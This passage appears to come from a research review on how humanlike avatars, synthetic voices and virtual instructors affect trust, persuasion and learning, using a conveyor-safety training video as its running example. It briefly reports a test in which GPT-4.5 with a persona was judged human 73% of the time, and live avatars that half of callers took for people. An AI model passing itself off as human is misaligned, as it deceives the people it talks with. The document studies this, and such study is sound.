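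Each doctor moved identically in all three styles, so this experiment separates appearance from animation better than the German one does. That makes it more plausible that jerky animation, rather than a drawn face, reduced the German cartoons' credibility. Still, an experiment with 66 people could easily miss effects as small as those Baake and colleagues reported.

The particular doctor mattered much more than the style. Participants rated one of the men lower on nearly every measure, and only 15% chose him, compared with 44% for the woman. Eleven participants complained about his lips, mouth or teeth. His script doesn't explain the low ratings, since other people had rated all three scripts as equivalent in advance. His voice probably doesn't either, because a further 63 people who heard only the recordings rated all three doctors about the same. An obvious flaw in one face can evidently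 lower ratings more than a complete change of style.

Parmar, Ólafsson and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Combinatorics of Virtual Agent Design Space to Maximize Persuasion*, varied appearance, voice and movement together. They recruited 305 Americans online for a ten-minute conversation with a virtual health counsellor. She urged them to appoint a health care proxy, a person who makes medical decisions for someone who no longer can. There were 12 versions of her:

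- Her body was still apart from the lips, or used gestures from a standard library, or copied a filmed counsellor's gestures, which an animator had reproduced by hand.
- Her voice was a recording of that counsellor or came from text-to-speech software.
- Her surface had realistic shading or a cartoon finish.

Shading made no difference to trust, to the credibility of the information or to persuasion. We can learn little about realism from this, because participants didn't find the version meant to be realistic any more realistic than the cartoon. They rated the cartoon slightly more suitable for the job (5.44 against 5.04 on a seven-point scale), whereas an earlier study by Ring and colleagues found the reverse for medical counselling. The human voice raised both trust and credibility.

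Participants found the information more credible when the counsellor used library gestures than when she stood still, at 5.86 against 5.38. But she also asked them at the start and end to rate their commitment to appointing a proxy from 1 to 10. Their commitment rose by 1.35 points with the still counsellor and by 0.41 with the hand-animated one, and it didn't rise with library gestures. Parmar and colleagues suggest that gestures distracted people from the argument, and that unnatural gestures distracted them most.

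This study casts doubt on the third premise of the overtrust argument, that credibility increases acceptance. Participants who trusted the counsellor more were no more likely to change their minds. Persuasion had a correlation of −0.005 with the credibility rating and 0.007 with trust. However, average commitment was already 7.35 at the start, which left little room for improvement, and choosing a proxy was probably hypothetical for most participants. The counsellor was also arguing for a decision, whereas a worker who hears that the stop button makes the conveyor safe must accept or reject a factual claim, and credibility may matter more there.

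### Faces and voices that do not match

If perceptual mismatch causes the uncanny valley, a human face with an artificial voice should be worse than a presenter that is artificial throughout. Gong and Nass (2007), in *When a Talking-Face Computer Agent is Half-Human and Half-Humanoid*, tested this with an actor and an animated head called Baldi. They combined each face with the actor's voice and with a synthetic one, matching the lips carefully in every case. One of the four resulting presenters then asked each of 80 students personal questions, such as what they felt most guilty about. The students typed their answers and afterwards rated how far they trusted the interviewer. Averaging the results for men and women gives these figures:

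| Face and voice | Trust rating (out of 7) | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human face, human voice | 4.96 | 17.7 |
| Human face, synthetic voice | 4.35 | 11.2 |
| Synthetic face, human voice | 4.30 | 9.0 |
| Synthetic face, synthetic voice | 4.96 | 11.3 |

The students rated both mismatched presenters as less trustworthy than either matched one, as Gong and Nass had predicted. They rated a crude talking head as trustworthy as a real man but told it about a third less, which suggests they trusted it less. They also wrote no more for the synthetic voice when it was paired with the synthetic face than with the human one. The clearest sign of a mismatch effect in what they disclosed is that they wrote least for the synthetic face with the human voice. However, each group had only 20 students.

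In a second experiment, another 80 students listened to book reviews of 134 to 193 words. This time, matching the face and voice made no difference to how well students thought they had understood or to their opinions of the books. A human voice did better with either face, probably because the synthetic speech of the time was hard to follow. Students in both experiments still took longer to judge a mismatched presenter, and women, but not men, found it stranger.

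Later work gives the mismatch account mixed support. Parmar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Mitchell and colleagues in which a robot with a human voice and a human with a synthetic voice seemed eerier than the matched pairs. But when Parmar and colleagues compared 12 versions of their own, they found few signs that one feature's effect depended on another, and they advise designers to use the best quality available for each. Canales and colleagues describe a study by Ferstl and colleagues in which a robot with a real person's voice and movements was the most likeable character, ahead of a realistic human character.

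Familiarity may explain why that robot was not penalized. Films have long given human voices to cartoon animals and machines, whereas people rarely speak with a synthetic voice unless they have a speech disability. Gong and Nass cite an experiment in which people judged a synthetic voice more harshly when it came with a human face than when it had no face. On that evidence, a company that can afford only a flat, mechanical voice would do better to leave out the photorealistic instructor. The problem should become rarer as synthetic voices improve.

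### Familiar faces, gender and borrowed authority

A realistic face may at least suggest that someone put effort into a video. People also respond to other features of a presenter's appearance, even though the video's maker picks these from a menu and they have no connection to the accuracy of the script.

Familiarity can also affect how credible an AI character seems. Purdue Polytechnic's *Polytechnic researchers find ‘familiar’ AI-powered virtual agents trusted more* describes a virtual reality experiment by Yang, Guo and Mousas. Participants talked about game development with two AI-driven characters, one with a generic appearance and the other with the look and voice of a professor they knew. Although both characters had the same knowledge of the subject, participants rated the professor's double as more knowledgeable, trustworthy and likeable. According to Guo, a few distinctive features,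 such as thick-framed glasses or a hairstyle, are enough to make a character familiar, and a cloned voice strengthens the effect.

The professor teaches game development, so participants may have responded to his expertise rather than his familiarity. Testing a double of a well-liked classmate would have separated the two explanations. The expertise explanation is at least as worrying for calibration. Believing a professor about his own subject is sensible if he is the one speaking or has checked what his double will say, but software can copy his face when neither is true. Similarly, workers who have learned to rely on the safety manager would also rely on the manager's clone in the conveyor lesson, even though the manager may never have read the script.

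Famous faces allow this on a larger scale. Baake and colleagues describe a TikTok channel on which AI versions of Albert Einstein and Marie Curie explain science, using scripts that neither scientist could have approved. The format reaches up to two million impressions. A presenter may also benefit from the reputation of an institution. In the German experiment, people who trusted science more in general rated the avatars higher on integrity and benevolence, although they had seen only a synthetic presenter describing an unnamed team's research.

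Gender also affects credibility, and the effect depends on the task. In *Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine AI* (Videira and DeAndrea, 2026), people evaluated male and female AI assistants that performed stereotypically masculine or feminine tasks. Neither gender was more credible overall. Assistants that seemed very feminine were the most credible on feminine tasks and the least credible on masculine ones, while the task did not affect the credibility of masculine assistants. This fits the German result, in which a male avatar seemed more expert on genetics, a natural science.

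In that experiment, the avatar's gender explained more of the variation in expertise ratings than its realism did. If the pattern extends to machinery, viewers of the conveyor lesson would doubt a female instructor more than a male one with the same script. Since the presenter's gender is unrelated to which instructions are true, it can change how readily viewers believe them but doesn't help viewers tell true from false. The same holds for a familiar or realistic face, unless it also changes how closely people listen. Canales and colleagues mention one direct test of whether people can tell true from false, in which McDonnell and colleagues asked people to detect lies. People did about equally well with several styles of avatar, with real video and with sound alone.

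### Telling an avatar from a person

Most of the presenters described so far were plainly artificial. Every student in the first experiment by Gong and Nass correctly identified Baldi's face as computer-made. Newer synthetic faces are much harder to identify. Baake and colleagues note that deepfakes, deceptive synthetic copies of people, have already crossed the uncanny valley. They cite a 2022 study by Nightingale and Farid in which people could not reliably tell synthetic portraits from photographs and, on average, rated the synthetic faces as slightly more trustworthy.

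A live conversation is a harder test, because the avatar has to react as well as look right. *Griffin* (2026), a report from Tavus, a San Francisco company that sells live avatars, introduces a model of the same name. After a one-minute video call, 48% of people took it for a real person. They did not know what they were talking to, according to Tavus's research page. No earlier system, including the company's own, had exceeded about 2%. Zhang (2026), in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, gives the count as 26 of 54 participants.

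The improvement seems to come largely from timing. Most live avatars handle the viewer's speech, the reply, the voice and the face in separate stages, and every handover adds delay and loses information such as tone. Griffin combines these stages. According to Zhang, it decides more than once a second whether to speak, murmur agreement, interrupt or stay quiet, then generates a matching voice and animates a figure from a single photograph. It listens while it talks, though it still reacts more slowly than a person.

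With 54 participants, the true rate for similar people could plausibly be between about 35% and 61%. To judge how well people can tell Griffin from a human, we also need to know how often they accept real callers as human, because some people will be suspicious of anyone. If they accepted 90% of real callers, the formula from the previous section would give a d′ of 1.33, meaning they could tell the two apart fairly well. If they accepted only 60%, d′ would be 0.30, which is close to guessing.

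A test can avoid this problem by having each judge talk to a person and a machine and then choose which is human. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes such a test for text chat. Judges picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to adopt a persona. They picked another model, LLaMa-3.1-405B, 56% of the time. Without the persona, these rates dropped sharply. Text has none of the facial clues that a video call provides, but the result suggests that a live avatar's words are unlikely to reveal that it is a machine.

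Zhang reports that Tavus is offering only a preview of Griffin to selected testers for now, because people could so easily mistake it for a human. The live avatars that most people meet are probably still easy to recognise in conversation. A scripted video is less demanding because its maker can discard bad takes and keep the clips short, and the viewer can't interrupt to see how the presenter reacts. People may therefore mistake a recorded avatar for a person even when the same technology wouldn't fool them in a live call.

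### Why older results may not carry over

Nearly all the experiments on realism compare one recognisably artificial character with another, so their results show what happens when a cartoon becomes a better imitation of a person. The effect could be larger and of a different kind when viewers stop noticing the imitation. In Gong and Nass's terms, the presenter then moves from the category of humanoid to that of human. The students in their experiment said they trusted the talking head as much as the actor but confided in it much less, and that reserve depended on their seeing that it was a machine.

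The uncanny valley might once have given viewers some protection against misplaced trust. Baake and colleagues discuss the idea that discomfort with an almost-human figure prompts people to examine what it says more carefully, but they found no sign of this with their avatars. A presenter that viewers take for human would not cause that discomfort.

Realism has also become weaker evidence that a video was carefully prepared. When a convincing human presenter required an actor, a camera crew and a day in a studio, an organisation that paid for them had some reason to have the script checked first. Viewers who trusted professional-looking videos more were relying on a crude but not unreasonable clue. Now that a single lecturer can make a talking portrait with free software, that clue is much less reliable, and viewers may take years to adjust. They could also overcorrect and start to doubt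 videos of real people.

The older experiments probably understate the effect on viewers who don't realise they are watching an avatar. A worker who mistakes the conveyor instructor for a filmed colleague may well assume that the colleague has safely cleared a jam before.

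## Synthetic voices and the voice effect

The safety manager can pay someone to record the instructor's script for the conveyor lesson or have text-to-speech software read it. For about twenty years, a standard guideline in educational psychology has favoured the recording because of the voice effect, the claim that people learn more from a recorded human voice than from a machine voice reading the same words.

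Social agency theory would attribute the voice effect to learners trying harder when they feel that a person is addressing them. A simpler explanation is that early synthetic speech was hard to follow, and making out the words left listeners with less attention for the lesson. If the simpler explanation is right, the disadvantage of machine voices should disappear once the speech is clear, even if it still sounds artificial, whereas if learners need to feel that they are listening to a person, it should last for as long as they can recognise the voice as a machine's.

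### The founding experiments

Mayer, Sobko and Mautone first reported the effect in 2003, using their narrated animation about lightning. *Deep Learning with Virtual Agents* (Siegle, 2022) describes their two experiments. In the first, students learned more from a person with an American accent than from one with a Russian accent. In the second, they learned more from a person than from "Bruce", a synthetic voice from a Macintosh G4 computer, and they much preferred the person. *Reconsidering the Voice Principle with Non-native Language Speakers* (Davis, Vincent and Park, 2019) gives the difference in speaker ratings as 1.45 standard deviations, which is very large.

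The lightning animation had no character on screen. Atkinson, Mayer and Merrill (2005) included one in two more experiments comparing human and synthetic voices. Students who heard the human voice did better on problems like those in the lesson (near transfer) and on less similar ones (far transfer). They also rated the speaker 0.76 and 0.83 standard deviations higher.

By 2014, five of the six comparisons Mayer counted favoured the human voice, with a median advantage in learning of 0.74 standard deviations. At that effect size, the average learner who hears a human voice outscores about 77% of those who hear a machine voice. *Research-Based Principles for Designing Multimedia Instruction* (Mayer, 2023) raises the count to six of seven, with the same median, and treats any effect above 0.40 as educationally important. But the newer count includes only experiments by Mayer and collaborators,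 not the retests by other groups.

Students learned less from the Russian-accented narrator than from the American one, perhaps because the accent was harder to follow. Both narrators were human, so this result counts against the social explanation. It isn't conclusive, since students may also feel less of a bond with a foreign speaker.

Mayer's later work also gave a weaker result. In a 2012 experiment that Davis and colleagues describe, Mayer and DaPra varied whether an on-screen character had a human or synthetic voice and how much it gestured and moved its face and eyes. The voice alone made no significant difference to retention or transfer. Lifelike movement improved transfer only when the voice was human. Mayer and DaPra suggested that a synthetic voice is a negative social cue that cancels the benefit of the movement.

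### Retests with better software

Craig and Schroeder (2017) tested whether the voice effect was a product of old software. According to Davis and colleagues, the virtual human in the experiment spoke with one of three voices: a Microsoft speech engine typical of the early 2000s, a modern engine called Neospeech, or a human recording. Retention did not differ significantly between the groups. On the transfer test, learners who heard the modern engine outscored those who heard the human recording by 0.54 standard deviations and those who heard the old engine by 0.41. By these figures, the old engine did slightly better than the human recording, so the experiment did not reproduce the original effect even with old software.

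Learners found the modern speech engine as credible as the human recording and as good at helping them learn, but less humanlike and less engaging. This fits poorly with social agency theory, because learners learned at least as much from the voice that seemed less human. Craig and Schroeder later ran the same comparison without a character on screen and got similar results.

In *How we trust, perceive, and learn from virtual humans*, Chiou, Schroeder and Craig (2020) added a measure of trust. They randomly assigned people online to a virtual human with one of three female voices: the old engine's, the modern engine's or a recording of a native English speaker. Voice quality did not significantly affect learning, but it did affect trust and other impressions. The human recording made the best impression overall, followed closely by the modern engine. Learners who trusted the virtual human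 more also tended to find it more credible, engaging and helpful for learning. A company that chose its narrator by trust ratings might therefore pay for a human recording that taught its workers no more than a synthetic voice would.

Davis and colleagues tested 172 non-native English speakers, comparing a modern synthetic voice with two human recordings, one with strong prosody and one with weak prosody. Prosody is the pattern of pitch, stress, pace and pauses in speech, and it conveys meaning beyond the words. For example, stressing "I" in "I didn't tell you to do that" implies that someone else did. Non-native listeners process such signals less efficiently, so speech with strong prosody may take them more effort to process. The three groups remembered equally well, but listeners rated the human voice with weak prosody above the synthetic one on four of seven scales, and the one with strong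 prosody significantly above it on only one.

Siegle's result contradicts the other retests. Siegle also used Neospeech and a two-minute lightning lesson, yet people who heard human recordings did better on both retention and transfer. The thesis comes from the same line of research, and Craig chaired its committee, so a difference in approach is unlikely to explain the result. The sample may have been a problem. Of the 197 people who started, Siegle removed 66 who didn't finish or left the test blank, and 50 whose answers matched someone else's word for word. That left 81 people across four versions of the lesson.

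Another possible reason is that Siegle hired professional voice artists. Differences between human narrators can affect learning. In *Does speaker's voice enthusiasm affect social cue, cognitive load and transfer*, people learned about a computer algorithm from either an enthusiastic or a calm human voice. In both experiments, the enthusiastic voice led to higher ratings of the speaker and better transfer. A retest that compares one person with one speech engine may therefore measure the effect of that person's delivery as much as the effect of a human voice.

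*Neural mechanisms of video learning influenced by pedagogical agents' image and voice* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did find an advantage for the human voice, but the synthetic voice sounded far from human. Before the main experiment, 15 listeners rated its naturalness at 2.13 out of 5, compared with 4.73 for the human voice. Thirty students then watched four two-minute videos about flight, each pairing a filmed or cartoon teacher with a human or synthetic voice. They scored 3.08 out of 5 on transfer questions after the human voice and 1.42 after the synthetic one. The voice affected retention only with the cartoon teacher, where students scored 14.83 out of 20 with the human voice and 11.33 with the synthetic one. With the filmed teacher, the synthetic voice did not significantly reduce retention, contrary to what research on mismatched faces and voices might suggest.

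Each video covered a different topic and had only one transfer question, so one unusually hard question could account for much of the difference in transfer scores.

Ma and colleagues also measured blood oxygen near the surface of the brain, which rises when an area is active. The human voice produced stronger activity at 4 of 48 measuring positions, in regions associated with language and with holding information in mind. They suggest that a human voice leads to deeper processing. They say they corrected for the number of tests, but the p-values they list, from 0.015 to 0.050, match the uncorrected ones. With 48 tests, two or three such results would occur by chance. Brain activity did not correlate significantly with transfer scores in any of the four conditions, so the scans add little to the case for the voice effect.

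Overall, the retests fit the effort explanation better than the social one, because the human advantage is clearest when the synthetic voice is crude and mostly disappears when the voice is easy to follow. Siegle's experiment is the main exception, so a good human narrator may still have some advantage over an average speech engine.

### Trust without extra persuasion

Most of these retests used concatenative text-to-speech, software that joins short pieces of recorded speech. Newer software uses neural networks to generate more natural speech. In *A New Uncanny Valley?*, Do, McMahan and Wisniewski (2022) compared a human recording with the standard (concatenative) and neural versions of Amazon's Joanna voice. They added the faint hiss of the human recording to both synthetic versions so that background noise would not reveal which voices were synthetic. An animated woman argued for about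 140 seconds that universities should make final-year students take comprehensive exams. The 79 listeners gave their opinion of such exams before and after the speech, then rated the speaker.

| | Standard synthetic voice | Neural synthetic voice | Human voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness, all listeners | 3.95 | 3.56 | 4.47 |
| Trustworthiness, men | 3.42 | 3.13 | 4.69 |
| Trustworthiness, women | 4.48 | 4.00 | 4.25 |
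| Shift in favour of the exams | 1.96 | 2.00 | 1.88 |

Listeners trusted the human voice about 0.85 standard deviations more than the neural synthetic voice. The difference came from the men, who trusted both synthetic voices less than the human one, while the women's ratings did not differ significantly. Only about 13 listeners of each gender heard each voice, so this pattern needs to be replicated before designers rely on it.

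Do and colleagues suggest that the neural voice may have fallen into an uncanny valley for sound. A misplaced pause might stand out more in a nearly human voice than in an obviously artificial one. However, the neural voice did not score significantly lower than the standard voice, so the experiment gives no firm evidence of an uncanny valley. It does show that a more natural synthetic voice is not necessarily trusted more.

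Do and colleagues found that all three voices were about equally persuasive. They cite two early studies that found the same pattern with cruder synthetic speech. Listeners thought better of a human speaker, but the argument changed their minds to the same extent with either voice. The health counsellor tested by Parmar and colleagues was also more trusted and credible with a human voice, but no more persuasive. Each group in the experiment by Do and colleagues had only about 26 people, so it could have missed a small or moderate effect on persuasion, but a large one is unlikely because the results agree across several generations of software.

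These results support the overtrust argument's second premise, that humanlike cues make a presenter more credible, but not its third, that credibility makes people accept more of what the presenter says. The exam speech may have been a poor test of the third premise, though, because students know a lot about exams and can judge an argument about them on its merits, unlike a new worker hearing about the stop button.

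In everyday use, whether people hear or read an AI system's answers may matter less to its credibility than whether they see it as a tool or a social actor. *Tool or Social Actor?* (Klein and Utz, 2026) surveyed users of conversational AI four times, starting with 618 people and ending with 485. Within each survey, seeing the AI as a tool or as a social actor was linked to how credible people found it, through their enjoyment and how intelligent they thought it was. Whether people mainly typed or talked showed no such link. The links with credibility did not hold when the study followed changes in the same person over time, so seeing AI as a social actor may not be what makes it credible. Users also chose whether to type or talk, and those who distrust talking machines may have typed.

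### What makes a voice sound trustworthy

Listeners form an impression of a speaker's trustworthiness within a second. Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann (2025), in *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?*, reviewed 24 studies of what that impression depends on, 14 with human speakers and 10 with voice-based machines. Almost all of them examined pitch, yet the review could not say whether a high or a low voice is more trustworthy in general. The answer seemed to depend on the situation:

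| Situation | Voice that listeners tended to trust more |
|---|---|
| Greetings and other first impressions in English | Higher pitch, rising intonation |
| Political and other public speaking | Lower pitch, faster speech |
| Investment decisions, with female voices | Higher pitch, faster speech |
| Health advice from a machine | Lower, slower and softer speech, but only as a weak trend |
| Emergencies and safety procedures | Higher pitch, faster and more varied speech |

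The most consistent result is that, outside health advice, listeners generally trust faster speakers more, perhaps because they take speed as a sign of knowledge and effort. The safety manager could therefore make viewers trust the conveyor instructor more by raising its speed setting, without changing the accuracy of the instructions.

Some of these patterns rest on little evidence. The study behind the "urgent" emergency voice had 30 participants, and the row on health advice comes from two studies. Pitch results for first impressions varied with the form of the question, as English-speaking listeners favoured higher voices when rating them on a scale but lower ones when choosing between two recordings. Only six of the 24 studies clearly defined trust or trustworthiness, so the results may mix credibility, liking and willingness to rely on the speaker.

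The review also describes an experiment in which listeners preferred a machine that spoke with their own accent, regardless of how expert it was. A company can now generate the same lesson in many accents and give each worker the most familiar one. That might make the lesson easier to follow, but it would also make the instructor more appealing for a reason unrelated to accuracy.

In *Evaluating trustworthiness across ethnically diverse human and commercial synthesised voices*, the same three researchers compared human voices directly with current synthetic ones. Six human speakers, two each of White, Black and south Asian ethnicity, recorded short sentences such as "Hi, the shops are still open," once in their natural tone and once while trying to sound trustworthy. Six voices from the commercial service Narakeet, with British, Nigerian and Indian accents, read the same sentences at default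 settings. In all, 180 listeners in the UK rated how trustworthy each recording sounded.

The synthetic voices, made with ordinary commercial software, scored about 0.9 points higher for trustworthiness on a seven-point scale than people speaking naturally. When the people tried to sound trustworthy, their ratings rose by about one point and the overall difference disappeared. Only the White human speakers then scored higher than the synthetic voices.

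The comparison may favor the synthetic voices, however. The human speakers recorded themselves at home on their own computers. One of them, speaking in his natural tone, averaged 2.7 seconds per sentence, while his synthetic counterpart averaged 1.5 seconds on the same sentences, and slower recordings received lower ratings. With only two speakers from each ethnic group, listeners' bias is also hard to separate from the qualities of particular voices. The sentences were harmless remarks that gave listeners nothing to doubt, so the ratings measure first impressions of a voice rather than trust in advice.

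Recordings with more jitter and shimmer, tiny irregularities in pitch and loudness, also received lower ratings, while higher-pitched recordings were rated higher. But the analysis included ten acoustic measures and only 12 speakers, so some of these links may reflect peculiarities of those speakers. Adjusting a synthetic voice to match these findings might not make other listeners trust it more.

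### Voices that pass for human

If listeners cannot hear a difference between a synthetic voice and a recorded human voice, the sound itself cannot make them learn more from one than the other. Any remaining voice effect would have to come from belief, with learners trying harder or trusting more because they think a person is speaking. The older experiments did not separate sound from belief, because anyone who heard the synthetic voice Bruce knew it was a machine.

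Researchers can separate the effect of how a voice sounds from the effect of what listeners believe about it by giving some voices false labels. In *The label effect in speech perception*, Kipp, Hanenberg and colleagues had 200 people rate short excerpts from novels. Human speakers read some of the excerpts, and voice clones (synthetic speech that imitates a particular person) made with ElevenLabs software read others. Each excerpt was labelled "human" or "AI-generated", and some labels were deliberately wrong. If ratings in such an experiment follow the label, listeners are responding to their beliefs about the voice, whereas if ratings follow the true source regardless of the label, listeners are responding to an audible difference between the clones and the human speakers.

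The same method could test what explains the remaining voice effect in teaching. One group would hear a clone of the instructor's voice labelled as a recording, the other would hear the same clone labelled as AI, and both would take a transfer test. Social agency theory predicts that the group given the "recording" label would do better. The effort explanation predicts no difference, because the words are equally easy to follow.

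As with faces, passing for human is probably harder in live conversation than in a recording. A live avatar's prosody has to suit an anxious question or a joke, whereas a fairly even delivery is enough for a narrator reading a short excerpt from a novel.

### Confident delivery of wrong instructions

As synthetic speech becomes easier to follow, its prosody may become a bigger risk than its artificial sound. People listen for signs of doubt in each other's speech, such as a pause, a slower pace or a rising tone at the end of a statement. These signs are imperfect but carry some information, because speakers tend to hesitate when unsure, whereas text-to-speech software normally doesn't produce them.

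A hypothetical example shows how much information the listener could lose this way. Suppose that one of the twelve conveyor instructions is wrong, and that a human trainer hesitates over half of all wrong instructions and a tenth of all correct ones. An instruction then has a 31% chance of being wrong if the trainer hesitates over it, and a 4.8% chance if the trainer delivers it fluently. The synthetic instructor delivers all twelve fluently, so each has an 8.3% chance of being wrong. A worker who interprets its fluency as they would the trainer's would underestimate the risk of error in each instruction by about two fifths, and would never hear the hesitation that might have prompted a question.

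This would happen even if the synthetic voice sounded no more confident than an average person. The worker would only have to apply a habit that works reasonably well with people. A voice tuned to sound brisk and assured could add to the problem, since listeners tend to trust faster speakers.

The experiments on voice quality cannot show how often this happens, because they didn't compare correct and incorrect content. A suitable experiment would have one voice read true and false claims with equal confidence, and another hesitate mainly over the false ones, as a knowledgeable but honest person might. If listeners use the hesitation, they should be better at telling true claims from false ones with the second voice.

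Experience with a voice might weaken its influence. In one security-screening study reviewed by Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues, the link between vocal cues and trust weakened as the conversation went on, possibly because people had more information to judge by. Someone who uses a live presenter every day can learn in this way, provided they find out about its mistakes, but a new worker watching a two-minute safety video has much less information to judge by.

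Speech software can also imitate hesitation, but pauses in random places would make workers doubt correct instructions as often as wrong ones. Pauses would help only if they came where the script was likely to be wrong, and a program that merely reads the script aloud cannot identify those places.

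## Whether humanlike presenters improve learning and retention

The safety manager wants workers to remember, weeks after the lesson, to cut the power before they reach into the conveyor. Whether an on-screen instructor helps depends on what it replaces. Any character, even a cartoon, might teach more than plain slides, and a more humanlike instructor might teach more than a cartoon. An AI-generated instructor that replaces a filmed trainer only has to teach as well as the trainer did, because it takes less time to produce and update. Each comparison needs its own evidence, since showing that a cartoon tutor beats plain slides gives the manager no reason to pay for a photorealistic one.

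### The persona effect

In 1997, James Lester and colleagues at North Carolina State University gave about a hundred middle-school pupils the plant-design game with one of five versions of Herman the Bug. The most expressive version moved about and gave several kinds of spoken advice, while the least expressive gave no advice. Pupils thought well of Herman even in the less expressive versions. The researchers called this the persona effect, the idea that a lifelike character's mere presence can improve pupils' impression of a lesson. Pupils also scored higher on a test after the game than before it. But every pupil had some version of Herman, so the experiment couldn't show how much they would have learned without him.

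Heidig and Clarebout reviewed the later experiments in 2011 and were sceptical. Results were mixed, and many experiments still had no comparison group without a character. They concluded that researchers should stop asking whether characters help in general and instead ask which designs help which learners, and under what conditions. In *Trusting and Learning From Virtual Humans that Correct Common Misconceptions* (2023), Schroeder, Chiou and colleagues observe that much of the design research has focused on technical choices, such as the character's voice.

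### How large the benefit is

Meta-analyses, which average the results of many experiments, have found a small benefit. *How Effective are Pedagogical Agents for Learning?* (Schroeder, Adesope and Gilbert, 2013) combined 43 studies with 3,088 participants. Characters helped school pupils more than students in higher education, and those that communicated through on-screen text helped more than those that spoke. Social agency theory would predict that speech helps more, since a voice is a stronger social cue than a caption. Text may have helped more because learners could reread it, or because the synthetic speech of the time was hard to follow.

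Castro-Alonso, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of Multimedia Pedagogical Agents Predicted by Diverse Theories*, combined 32 comparisons involving 2,104 people. Learners with a character scored an average of 0.20 standard deviations higher than those without one. The advantage was 0.38 for two-dimensional characters and 0.11 for three-dimensional ones.

For example, suppose that 80% of workers would pass a test after a conveyor lesson without a character, and that test scores follow a bell curve.

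| Benefit in standard deviations | Learners without a character whom the average learner with one outscores | Pass rate | Extra passes per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 (three-dimensional characters) | 54% | 83% | 29 |
| 0.20 (all characters) | 58% | 85% | 51 |
| 0.38 (two-dimensional characters) | 65% | 89% | 89 |

A trainer with a class of twenty would not notice an average benefit, because only about one more trainee would pass. The benefit could still be worthwhile for a company with thousands of workers if the character costs little. However, the workers may gain less than the average because they are adults, and the best evidence of a benefit concerns children. *Virtual Characters Help K–12 Students Learn and Improve Motivation* (2025), published in *Review of Educational Research*, is a meta-analysis of what its authors call the most comprehensive dataset on the subject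 so far.

The benefit may be small because a character also draws attention away from the lesson. *The facts about the effects of pedagogical agents on learners’ cognitive load* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two opposing effects. A character can direct learners to what matters and make them feel that someone is talking to them, but eye-tracking studies have found that learners look away from the other pictures to watch it. If the two effects roughly cancel, a character should hardly change how hard a lesson feels.

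Li, Wang and colleagues combined 24 studies and found that characters reduced cognitive load, the mental effort that learners report, by only 0.05 standard deviations. The published margin of error runs from −0.120 to −0.014, but the estimate of −0.053 is the midpoint of −0.120 and +0.014. The second minus sign may therefore be a typo, in which case the true effect could be zero.

### Clark and Choi's objection

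Richard Clark and Sunhee Choi raised a more basic objection to this research in the mid-2000s. In many experiments, the group that saw a character also received help that the other group did not, such as hints, explanations or pointing to the right part of a diagram. Any of these could improve test scores without the character.

Suppose one group of workers reads slides about the conveyor, while another watches an instructor point to the isolator switch and explain why the stop button isn't enough. If the second group does better, the explanation may be the reason, and a recorded voice and an arrow on the slide could have given the same help. Clark and Choi therefore argued that the comparison group should get the same information and guidance in the simplest form available. When they ran such a comparison in an English grammar lesson, students who had an arrow and a voice learned about as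 much as students who had an animated character.

A meta-analysis can't remove this problem. If the experiments don't separate the effect of the character from the effect of extra explanations, averaging 43 of them only gives a more precise estimate of the combined effect.

Some newer experiments make a fairer comparison by using the same words in every version of a lesson. Li, Barry and Cukurova (2024), in *Adult learners' recall and recognition performance and affective feedback*, gave adults a food hygiene lesson from a real staff training course. Some watched the original instructor on video, and others read a transcript. Half an hour later, the viewers scored 56.5 out of 100 for recalling details and the readers 56.7. For recognising facts, the viewers scored 60.1 and the readers 60.0. Watching the instructor did not improve memory, even though the viewers spent an average of 9.7 minutes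 on the lesson and the readers 6.0. Most people still preferred video.

Reading differs from watching in more than the absence of a face, because a reader can skim or reread. The result also comes from a lesson made mostly of facts, and a visible teacher may be more useful for showing people how to do something. *Video Lectures With AI-Generated Instructors* (Arkün-Kocadere and Çağlar-Özhan, 2024) describes an earlier study in which students learned facts better from a voice over the course handbook than from videos that showed the instructor, but learned procedures better when they could see the instructor at a whiteboard. Clearing a conveyor is a procedure, so a visible instructor may have an advantage there, particularly one who demonstrates the steps, though most AI avatars only talk.

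### Whether a more humanlike character teaches more

The meta-analyses give little support for the idea that more lifelike characters teach more, as they should if social cues make learners try harder. Castro-Alonso and colleagues found that a character's voice, movement and nonverbal communication mostly made no clear difference to how much it helped. They also found a larger benefit for two-dimensional characters than for three-dimensional ones. They had predicted this, reasoning that unnecessary detail takes up attention that learners need for the lesson.

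However, a two-dimensional character can look more human than a crude three-dimensional one. The two kinds also appeared in different experiments, with different lessons and learners, so these averages don't show that a two-dimensional character would have taught more in the same lesson.

The evidence on mental effort is similar. Cartoon characters reduced it by 0.12 standard deviations, while more humanlike characters and real people had no significant effect. But the differences between the three types could be due to chance.

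Viewers can notice that one presenter is more human than another without learning more from that presenter. Arkün-Kocadere and Çağlar-Özhan describe a 2021 experiment by Horovitz and Mayer in which human and virtual instructors acted either happy or bored. Students could tell the moods apart, more accurately with the human instructors, but learned about the same amount in every case. As the previous section described, listeners have also mostly done as well on learning tests with modern synthetic voices as with human ones, even when they found the synthetic voices less humanlike.

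Adding more human figures may not improve quiz scores. *Synthetic Media in Multilingual MOOCs* (2026), a review of AI-generated teaching, describes an online course with 133 students in which a humanoid character appeared throughout the slides. The character was associated with higher quiz scores and greater satisfaction. Avatars that represented the student or classmates affected motivation but did not raise scores further.

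*Evaluating the Effectiveness of AI-Supported Digital Training* (Kašiković, Dedijer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 set of meta-analyses by Beege and colleagues on videos with and without a visible instructor. Seeing the instructor helped people remember the material but didn't reliably help them apply it. If even a real face has such a modest effect, making a good synthetic face slightly better is unlikely to improve learning much.

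### AI-generated instructors compared with filmed ones

Replacing a filmed instructor with an AI-generated one can save a lot of work. For *Comparing human-made and AI-generated teaching videos*, Netland, von Dzengelevski and colleagues (2025) spent about 16 to 28 hours on each three-minute video with a human teacher. The AI version usually took three or four hours, including the time to discard unsuitable pictures. With savings this large, an AI-generated instructor is worth using even if it teaches only about as well as a human one.

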